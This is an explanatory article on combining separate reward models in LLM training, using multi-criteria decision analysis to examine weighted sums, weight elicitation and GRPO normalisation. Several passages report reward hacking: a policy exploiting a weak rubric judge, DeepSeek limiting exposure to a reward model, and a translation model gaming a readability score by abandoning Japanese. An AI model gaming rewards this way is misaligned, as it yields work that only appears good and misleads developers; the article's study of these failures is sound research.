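# Combining reward models for separate qualities: lessons from multi-criteria decision analysis

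## What is being combined, and what has decision analysis to do with it?

Developers of large language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm needs one number per response, but people want several qualities in a response, such as accuracy, safety and clarity. Many developers therefore score the qualities separately and then have to combine the scores. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a branch of operations research, have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s, for decisions such as where to build a power station. They have developed many methods and have long disagreed about the methods' flaws.

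### From preferences to a score

The language model in training is known as the policy. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution over responses: for a prompt $x$ it gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and generating a response means drawing one from that distribution. Training changes the probabilities. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that the training maximises, the expected reward, which is each response's probability times its reward, summed over all responses. Most recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. In the notation of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the objective for one prompt is

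$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward, KL measures how far the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

For a mathematics problem, a program can produce the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one. Most requests have no known answer. The usual substitute is a reward model, a model that scores a response to a prompt. Its training data are comparisons: annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. To get from picks to scores, developers rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

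$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that an annotator prefers the first response. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. The training procedure adjusts the reward model until the responses that annotators preferred come out as the likely winners. (The loss, as Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, writes it, is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons.)

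The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 3 from a model of accuracy isn't comparable to a 3 from a model of clarity. This does no harm with a single reward model, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to add the scores of two.

### Why there are several scores

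Paunova gives the example of a customer service chatbot that should be helpful, harmless, honest, concise and in keeping with the company's tone. These aims conflict, since a full explanation is long and a very cautious bot turns away legitimate questions. If annotators give only an overall preference, each weighs the aims in their own unstated way, and the reward model learns some average of those weightings that nobody chose. Paunova concludes that a single score cannot capture such trade-offs without an implicit and often unintended ranking of priorities.

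This is right about the overall score, but the combined reward is also a single number. Splitting quality into criteria still requires priorities, but it moves them into an aggregation rule, the function that turns a response's criterion scores into one number, where a developer can at least read and change them. Paunova estimates that annotating each aspect separately typically costs about three times as much as annotating overall preference.

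A common way to get the separate scores is to train a reward model for each criterion. *LexReward* (2026) does this for Chinese legal answers, with one Bradley-Terry model for each of three dimensions (element, style and chain). The three models start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the preference data they are trained on.

The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is a working example of combined rewards. For reasoning problems, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, added a reward for a correct answer to a reward for the required format, with equal weight. Fixed rules determined both rewards. The model then tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the team added a third reward, equal to the proportion of words in the target language. Their tests showed that this slightly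 lowered performance. They kept the reward, knowingly trading some performance for output that people found more readable.

For general requests, the team trained two reward models, one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its responses received only the matching score, so training never added the two scores together. The same policy still had to answer both kinds of prompt, and the proportion of each kind presumably helped set the balance between helpfulness and safety, as weights would in a combined score.

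The other common form is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model (a second language model) checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt in medicine and science. The judge marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

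Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets item $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. The team set the weights by hand: 1.0 for items labelled Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall (an error to avoid, worded so that avoiding it earns the credit). Suppose a rubric has one item of each kind. A response that misses only the Essential item scores 1.9 out of 2.9. A response that meets the Essential and Pitfall items but misses the other two gets the same score, because 0.7 and 0.3 add to 1.0. It seems unlikely that anybody intended an important point and an optional one to make up for an essential one.

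Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge combine the criteria itself, by reading the whole rubric and returning one overall grade. This variant gave the strongest results overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. In a separate check, judges of several sizes scored practitioner-approved medical answers against deliberately altered versions. When they could see the rubric, judges of every size picked the approved answer more often, and the small judges gained the most. This is decent evidence that written criteria help a judge, but little evidence for adding them up with fixed weights, since the judges there gave one overall grade.

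Training recipes often put one weighted sum inside another. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training for agents that search the web and write long reports. A judge scores each rubric item from 0 to 4, and the rubric reward is the mean of these scores, weighted by importance. A second weighted sum combines this reward with rewards for format, citation quality and sufficient use of search. The rubric reward has the largest weight of the four because it provides the main signal about content. An item's weight in the total is its share of the rubric's importance multiplied by the weight of the rubric reward, so it is always smaller than that share.

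The scores in such a sum can also come from different kinds of scorer. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another Chinese model, divides the aims of general training into foundational correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality, and supervises them with hand-written rules, trained reward models and generative models used as judges. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Generative models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

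### From combined reward to training signal

Most of these recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy generates a group, a set of responses that the algorithm will compare with each other. DeepSeekMath's groups had 64 responses, and those for DeepSeek-R1 had 16. Each response gets its reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts this into an advantage:

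$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory the second model would need.

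The overall scale of a combined reward therefore has no effect on the advantages. Doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so only the ratios between the weights matter. The division by $\sum_j w_j$ in the rubric formula, which Gunjal and colleagues include to make prompts with different rubrics comparable, cancels in the same way. In the standard form, the criteria are merged before this normalisation, although some recipes normalise each reward separately before adding them.

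### The decision matrix

The basic object in MCDA is the decision matrix, a table with a row for each option, a column for each criterion, a score in each cell and a weight for each column. A city choosing a hospital site might list four plots of land as rows and cost, travel time and flood risk as columns. An aggregation rule then combines the scores in each row into an overall assessment of that option. The simplest rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its column's weight and adds the results along the row.

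Training with several rewards fits this table closely. The options are the responses in a group, and the criteria are the qualities the developers chose to score. Reward models, rules or a judge fill in the cells. The developers set the weights, and the result for each row is the combined reward. When rubrics are written for each prompt, each prompt has its own table and columns, and most cells hold a one or a zero.

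Take two criteria, accuracy and clarity, both scored from 0 to 1, and a group of three responses:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Plain sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.22 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | +1.22 |

The plain sum ranks c first, then a, then b. Training on this group would make c more likely and b less likely, and would not push a either way, because its score equals the group's mean. A response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group. If the policy had not generated b, the mean of the other two would be 1.05, and a would have an advantage of −1.

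Response c beats b on both criteria, so any positive weights will put c above b. MCDA calls b dominated, meaning that some other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Response a is more accurate than c, but c is clearer. If accuracy has exactly twice the weight of clarity, the two tie at 1.6, and if it has any more, a comes first. The scores alone don't determine which is better, and most of MCDA is about what to do in such cases. The analytic hierarchy process, for instance, derives the weights from pairwise judgments of importance, while outranking methods compare the options pair by pair instead of adding scores.

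### Where the fit is loose

MCDA usually ranks a fixed list, once. The hospital committee scores its four plots, and the plots do not change in response. A policy does change. Training keeps generating new responses and keeps shifting probability towards whatever scored well, including responses that scored well by mistake. (MCDA has a branch for problems in which constraints define the options and nobody lists them in advance. Training looks more like that than like the choice of a plot.)

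Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained a small policy on medical rubrics with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three much stronger models check the judge's marks. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of newly earned rubric credit that all three stronger models rejected. It rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a better judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% without climbing, so much of the problem came from the weak judge. But that judge was the same model throughout, so its marks became less reliable because the responses had changed. Guo and colleagues met a related problem with DeepSeek-R1. They used preference-based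 rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because they had found that longer exposure could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

The other difference is that MCDA advises a person, whereas training uses the combined reward directly to update the policy. If MCDA recommends the plot on the flood plain, somebody on the committee will object, and the group can revisit the weights or notice that it left out a criterion. Much of the field's practical advice depends on this chance to object. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the precursor of DeepSeek-R1, on 512 responses per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses, far more than any team could read. Developers can inspect samples, stop a run and change the weights, but by then the combined reward has already changed the policy.

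## When is a weighted sum justified, and what does a weight mean?

Since the combined reward changes the policy before anyone can object to a particular ranking, the aggregation rule has to be roughly right from the start. The usual rule is a weighted sum. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) gives the standard training objective with one weight per reward, each between 0 and 1 and together adding up to 1, and treats the weights as known. Multi-attribute value theory, the part of MCDA that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book, gives the conditions under which a weighted sum can represent a person's preferences, and defines exactly what the weights mean when it does.

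### The conditions for adding

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, write the theory's weighted sum as

$$v(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, v_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an option's level on criterion $i$, and the function $v_i$ converts that level to a value from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Each $v_i$ can be curved, so that early improvements count for more than later ones. The training objective adds the scores without transforming them, which amounts to assuming that every $v_i$ is a straight line.

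With three or more criteria, some sum of this kind fits a person's preferences if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the trade-offs among any of the criteria do not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose a developer scores safety, detail and brevity. For a question about household chemicals, the developer might accept a hundred extra words in exchange for more detail, provided the answer is safe. If the answer explains how to make a toxic gas, extra detail makes it worse, and the developer would want the short version. The trade-off between detail and brevity has reversed because safety changed, and no choice of weights or curves will produce a sum that agrees with these preferences. (With only two criteria there is no third to hold fixed, so the theory needs a stricter condition on how the trade-offs at different levels fit together.)

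Sometimes changing the criteria can make a weighted sum appropriate. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but cares much less about having one if the other is already there. Both are places to exercise, so replacing them with a single criterion for exercise facilities removes the problem. A rubric with one item for giving an example and another for giving an analogy may have the same problem, and combining them into one item for illustrating the point might fix it.

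Clarity can be worth less in a false answer than in an accurate one. Suppose the value of a response to the reader is its accuracy multiplied by its clarity, both from 0 to 1. Raising clarity from 0.2 to 0.8 then adds 0.54 to the value of a response with accuracy 0.9, but only 0.06 if the accuracy is 0.1. A sum of the scores' logarithms can still represent these preferences, as long as no score is zero, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Adding the plain scores can rank responses wrongly. A response with accuracy 0.9 and clarity 0.2 then scores 1.1, above the 1.0 for a response with 0.5 on both, even though its value to the reader is lower (0.18 compared with 0.25).

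Smith and Dyer give an example with the same structure, in which a person values quality of life multiplied by a function of years lived. If asked for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally answer 0.6. The additive formula requires 0.45, which the person could find only by considering how many years of life each half of the improvement is worth. Smith and Dyer say that almost nobody asks the question that way. Analysts score each criterion by itself and add the scores, which is safe only under a further condition called difference independence, meaning that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Training a separate reward model for each criterion seems to be the same practice, since raters who compare two responses for clarity don't consider how much accuracy they would give up for more clarity.

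Before adding scores, they advise asking whether trade-offs between two criteria depend on the levels of the others, and whether the value of improving one criterion depends on the levels of the others. For accuracy and clarity, the answer to the second question is surely yes. A sum is still a decent approximation if accuracy only varies between 0.8 and 0.9, since the same gain in clarity is then worth between 0.48 and 0.54, but not if some responses are false. If a clear falsehood is worse than a muddled one, because more readers believe it, then the reader prefers clarity in accurate responses but not in false ones, and even taking logarithms won't make a sum work.

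Both the second question and the sum make sense only if differences between scores mean something. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a doctor who rates cities for a job, giving San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. These scores rank the cities, but they also imply that moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Squaring the scores would keep the ranking but change the relative sizes of the differences. Some economists distrust the idea of strength of preference because it doesn't correspond to any observable choice. Smith hoped to avoid it by measuring everything in willingness to pay, but the usual way of doing that needs the same independence conditions.

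### A weight is a rate of exchange

The weights in a weighted sum only set the rates at which one score trades for another. If safety has weight 3 and clarity weight 1, a response can lose one point of safety, gain three points of clarity and keep the same total. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) similarly defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a loss on another. Morton compares the scores to amounts in pounds, euros and dollars, with weights as the exchange rates. In a weighted sum, these rates are constant. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule fully compensatory, because a good enough score elsewhere can make up for any deficit.

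The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies, so "safety is three times as important as clarity" does not state a rate of exchange between the two. Suppose safety scores run from 0 to 1 and clarity scores from 0 to 10, and the developer sets the weights at 3 and 1. The full range of safety is then worth 3 points of combined reward, and the full range of clarity is worth 10. If a colleague now reports safety as a percentage, the same weights make its range worth 300, even though nobody's view of safety has changed. Morton says that people can answer questions about the relative importance of criteria, but that the questions are meaningless. It makes sense to ask how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives, but not whether money or lives matter more.

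*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a British government guide, uses the example of choosing a family car. Safety is important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps to choose between them.

A yes-or-no rubric item has only two levels, met or missed, so asking how important it is comes close to asking how much meeting it is worth. The labels that Gunjal and colleagues turned into weights, such as Essential and Optional, therefore have a reasonably definite meaning, which they would not have if they were attached to the scores of two reward models.

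### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is the usual way to elicit weights properly. People compare the value of swings, where a swing is the improvement from a stated worst level to a stated best level on one criterion. Suppose that, on a sample of responses, a safety model's scores run from −1 to 1 and a clarity model's from −4 to 4, and that equal steps in each score are equally valuable.

1. The developer reads the responses at both ends of each range, so that "worst" and "best" refer to actual texts.
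2. The developer imagines a response at the worst level on both criteria and chooses which one to raise to its best level. (Morton has a fairy godmother put this question to a house buyer.) Say the developer chooses safety. The safety swing gets 100 points.
3. The developer judges how much the other swing is worth in comparison. Say the clarity swing is worth 40% as much, which gives it 40 points.
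4. Dividing by the ranges gives the weights for the raw scores: 100/2 = 50 for each point of safety and 40/8 = 5 for each point of clarity.

The developer can then use real pairs of responses to check an implication of the result, such as 0.4 points of safety being worth 4 points of clarity.

The safety swing is worth 2.5 times the clarity swing, but the safety weight is ten times the clarity weight. A developer who skipped the last step and applied weights of 2.5 and 1 to the raw scores would make the clarity swing worth more than the safety swing (8 versus 5).

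Trade-off weighting gets the same numbers from a different comparison. The developer compares a response with the best safety and worst clarity to one with the worst safety and best clarity, then lowers the first one's safety until the two seem equally good. With the judgments above, this happens at a safety score of −0.2, which is 0.8 above the worst score, or 40% of the safety swing.

If a developer rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 over its current range, the weights have to change when the ranges do. Suppose a filter removes the most dangerous responses, so that safety scores now run only from 0 to 1. The safety swing is half what it was, so its weight should fall from 100 to 50. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the general rule for straight-line value functions, which is that the new weight is the old weight times the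 ratio of the new range to the old. On the raw scores, a point of safety is still worth ten points of clarity.

People adjust their weights too little when the ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Their index is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none, and Monat reports a mean of 0.34. In 1978, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight criteria for apartments and for sites of liquefied natural gas plants. Monat lists the sensitivity to range in that study as negligible.

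The wording of the question makes a large difference, though. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods, for which Monat reports a range-sensitivity index of 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 with trade-offs. Fischer suggested that people who rate importance may supply their own context. A developer who calls safety very important is probably thinking of the range from harmless to catastrophic, regardless of the range the reward model's scores cover.

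An index of 0.62 can still be too low. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses among three cars priced within $200 of each other. When scores are rescaled to the local range, the cheapest car wins with 7 points out of 10, although it is the worst or equal worst on fuel economy, performance and style. Fully adjusting the weights cuts the weight of price to about 0.18, and the car that is best on everything else wins easily. With weights adjusted to an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. The example is extreme because Monat built it around a heavily weighted criterion on which the options barely differ. But a safety score could easily be such a criterion when most responses are harmless.

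The better methods for eliciting weights are also biased. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, gave 336 people a choice of apartments and found that trade-off weights shifted with the criterion used as the reference in the questions. Using both the most and the least important criterion as references reduced the bias. They also report earlier findings that swing weighting gives minor criteria too much weight and major ones too little. If that holds for developers, they will underweight the criterion they care about most.

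Monat's remedy is to fix the two ends of each scale once, using the decision maker's experience rather than the current options, and then to use ordinary importance weights. Fixed ends seem a good idea in training, where the responses keep changing. Monat also doubts that swing weights belong on fixed scales, since they would correct for range twice, once in the scale and once in the weight. This seems mistaken, because a swing weight is the value of moving between two stated levels, whether or not those levels come from the current options.

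### The unit of a Bradley-Terry score

Training a reward model on comparisons leaves the zero point of its scores arbitrary. This does no harm in a weighted sum, because shifting one model's scores for all responses to a prompt changes their totals equally. The unit is a bigger problem, because it depends on the raters and the developer doesn't choose it.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a rater with limited attention. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with $k(R_1 - R_2)$ in place of the difference between scores. Here $R$ is the value the rater would assign after full consideration, and $k$ measures how much attention the comparison gets. If $k$ is the same for every pair, the Bradley-Terry scores come out as $kR$, so their order is right but their unit depends on $k$.

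Xing considers a single reward, but the same reasoning applied to two reward models gives each its own unit. Suppose a certain improvement in clarity and a certain improvement in accuracy are each worth exactly 1 to a fully attentive reader. Let $k$ be 2 for clarity, which is easy to see, and 0.5 for accuracy, which takes work to check. Raters then prefer the clearer response 88% of the time and the more accurate one 62% of the time, and the reward models learn gaps of 2 and 0.5. A sum with equal weights counts the clarity improvement four times as much as the accuracy improvement, only because accuracy is harder to judge.

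A Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably raters pick one response over the other, which can be very different from how much the difference matters. The gap is 2.9 if 95% of raters prefer the response that spells a name correctly, but only 0.8 if 70% prefer the response with the correct drug dose because the rest miss the error.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this. Xing proves that comparison data alone cannot separate value from attention, because a small gap may mean that two responses are close in value or that the difference is hard to see. Attention can also vary from pair to pair within a criterion, which can make even the order wrong. In one of Xing's examples, the majority picks the better response in every pair, but the fitted scores still put the second-best response first. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, contain cycles that exceed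 sampling noise and that no single score can represent. So the conversion from swing weighting is only approximate. An advantage of swing weighting is that the developer judges the texts at the ends of each range instead of the scores, but this helps only if the developer reads carefully enough to notice the wrong dose.

A final difficulty is that a weighted sum of raw scores counts equal gains equally, however high the score already is. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes subtracting the score of a reference response and taking the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability for the remaining gap, which gives diminishing returns. Going from 0 to 1 above the reference then adds 0.38, while going from 3 to 4 adds 0.03. In the terms of value theory, this transformation supplies the missing value function $v_i$.

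### A balanced response that no weights select

Even with correct units, a weighted sum of plain scores can never choose certain responses. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on accuracy and clarity, so that none dominates another. If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity has weight $1 - w$, the totals are $w$, $1 - w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at least 0.5, so one of the lopsided responses always beats the balanced one. Many readers would prefer the balanced response to one that is perfectly clear and entirely false, but no choice of weights gives it the highest total of the three.

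Curved value functions can rank the balanced response first. If the developer takes the square root of each score before adding them with equal weights, the balanced response gets 0.67 and the other two get 0.5. Rules that limit how much a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another have a similar effect.

The plain sum can be defended on the grounds that training maximises an average over the policy's responses. A policy that gives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced response's (0.45, 0.45) on both criteria. Mixing the three responses in all proportions produces every point in the triangle between their scores, so the set of attainable averages is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In a convex set, each point that no other point dominates has the highest weighted total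 for some choice of weights. On this view, rejecting the balanced response is correct because a mixture does better.

The mathematics is correct, but it concerns averages, and each user gets a single response. The half-and-half policy gives a response that is either accurate but unreadable or clear but false. If a response's value is its accuracy times its clarity, every response from this policy is worth 0, while the balanced response is worth about 0.2. Multiplying the policy's average scores gives 0.25, but no single response has those scores.

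At equal weights, the weighted sum gives every mixture of the two lopsided responses the same score, so it doesn't favour the half-and-half mixture. At any other weights, the highest-scoring policy always gives the same one of the two. The penalty for drifting from the reference model makes the policy less extreme. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and the weights are equal, the balanced response has a probability of 23% when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.3% when $\beta = 0.01$.

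Whether to apply a utility curve before or after averaging depends on the criterion. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that linear weights may fail to capture the intended behaviour. Many methods therefore use a curved utility function, which they apply to the total reward from a whole run of actions instead of to each step's reward. When a chatbot answers a single question, the natural run is one response, so the developer should apply the curve to that response's scores and then average across responses. Computing cost should be averaged first, because the operator pays the total bill, and a mixture of long and short responses is as good as a steady medium length.

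## Why do equal weights not give each criterion equal influence?

Weights set how many points on one criterion make up for a point lost on another, but a criterion's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the responses differ on it. Suppose accuracy and clarity both have weight 1. Among the responses to a prompt, the accuracy scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.5, and the clarity scores have one of 0.05. A typical difference in accuracy then changes the total ten times as much as a typical difference in clarity. If the scores are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, the total puts two random responses in the same order as accuracy 97% of the time. It agrees with clarity only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

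A criterion's effective weight is the influence it actually has on the order of responses. For uncorrelated criteria, it is proportional to the stated weight times the standard deviation, which gives a ratio of ten to one in this example. The term comes from Stanley and Wang's 1968 work on test scores. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the original definition as the covariance of the criterion's weighted score with the total, divided by the total's variance. That definition measures shares of variance, so the same example gives 99% to 1%.

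They describe a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the publication scores have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications account for seven ninths of the variance of the dean's index and the others for one ninth each. (The paper prints 1/63 for each of the others, but the three shares have to add up to 1.) Dividing each score by its standard deviation removes this imbalance, but correlation between the scores can cause another. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the index, compared with 0.23 for publications. A rubric with two items that test nearly the same thing has the same problem. In most of the real indices they examined, correlations like these meant that no set of non-negative weights could produce the stated importance.

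Unequal influence isn't always a mistake. If responses are all about equally clear, a developer has no reason to choose between them on clarity. But clarity scores can also have a small spread just because of the unit the reward model uses, and the developer can't tell which is the case from the standard deviation alone.

### Adding first and normalising afterwards

GRPO in its usual form adds the criteria before it normalises. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the correlation between criterion $i$ and the resulting advantage is

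$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the criterion's scores and $\sigma$ that of the totals. The proof is short. A criterion's covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other criteria. Dividing by $\sigma$ turns this into its covariance with the advantage, and dividing by $\sigma_i$ turns that into a correlation, because the advantage has a standard deviation of 1. (The theorem assumes a very large group. In a real group, the group's own estimates take the place of these quantities.)

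For uncorrelated criteria, the formula reduces to $\sigma_i / \sigma$. In the example above, $\sigma$ is about 0.502, so the correlations are 0.995 for accuracy and 0.0995 for clarity, again a ratio of ten to one. Normalising the totals doesn't help, because it divides them all by the same number.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards. BLEURT is a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability scores how easy the Japanese is to read. On the test set, the standard deviation of the readability scores was 2 to 3.5 times that of the accuracy scores within each type of text. Training with GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was a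 simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model rated the trained model's translations above the untrained model's in only 36% of comparisons.

### Normalising each criterion before adding

The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to normalise each criterion within the group and then add:

$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

If the $K$ criteria are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. With two criteria, these correlations are equal even if the criteria are correlated with each other. With three or more, they can differ, which is the dean's second problem again. Multiplying one reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, no longer changes the advantage, so the developer doesn't need to know the reward models' units.

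With this change, Llama's translations kept their accuracy (0.66) and gained slightly in readability (0.69), and the judge preferred them to the untrained model's 69% of the time. Normalising also beat GRPO with the two other small models, by 77% to 66% and by 89% to 53%. But the readability scores were flawed because they rewarded text in the wrong language. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 69% of the GRPO-trained Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% with normalisation. When the team added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share of such output fell to about 1%, and its win rate of 71.5% was close to the 74% with normalisation, so most of the improvement there came from fixing the reward.

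A third experiment, which trained models to follow instructions, is harder to judge. It used one reward for quality and another for staying near a reference length, and the two conflicted. GRPO raised the Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. The normalised version left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behaviour when rewards conflict. That is right if the developer wants the two rewards to have equal influence, but a developer who cares mostly about quality might prefer GRPO's result.

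Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, arrived at nearly the same method from a different problem. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail criteria. The totals could be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO gives the two responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in all three cases, although a response that is better on both criteria presumably deserves a stronger push than one that is better on a single criterion. Their method normalises each criterion separately, adds with weights $w_i$, and then normalises again over the whole batch of prompts:

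$$A_g = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{R_i(g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}, \qquad \hat{A}_g = \frac{A_g - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

Before the batch step, a response that wins on one criterion gets an advantage of +0.71, and a response that wins on both gets +1.41. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add criteria. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

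Separate normalisation doesn't preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues also describe three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero, and they write that GDPO would not. But each response's second score is one minus its first, so with equal weights the normalised scores also cancel. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply separate normalisation to continuous scores for image captions and prove that, with the rest of the group fixed, GRPO cannot distinguish two responses with the same total. Any other rule that combines the scores into a single number must also tie some responses that differ.

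These are some of the results in *GDPO*, where both methods used equal weights:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
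| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Over the length limit | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. Before training, the small model scored 29.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 91.5% of its answers were overlong. GDPO roughly preserved that accuracy while reducing the share of overlong answers. On easier mathematics benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO often scored within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead with the larger models.

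Normalising didn't make the weights reliable either. With either method, halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how many answers were too long, because the length limit was much easier to satisfy than correctness. The number clearly rose only when the weight was cut to a quarter of its original value. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also found that performance on the main task could deteriorate when normalised rewards were summed.

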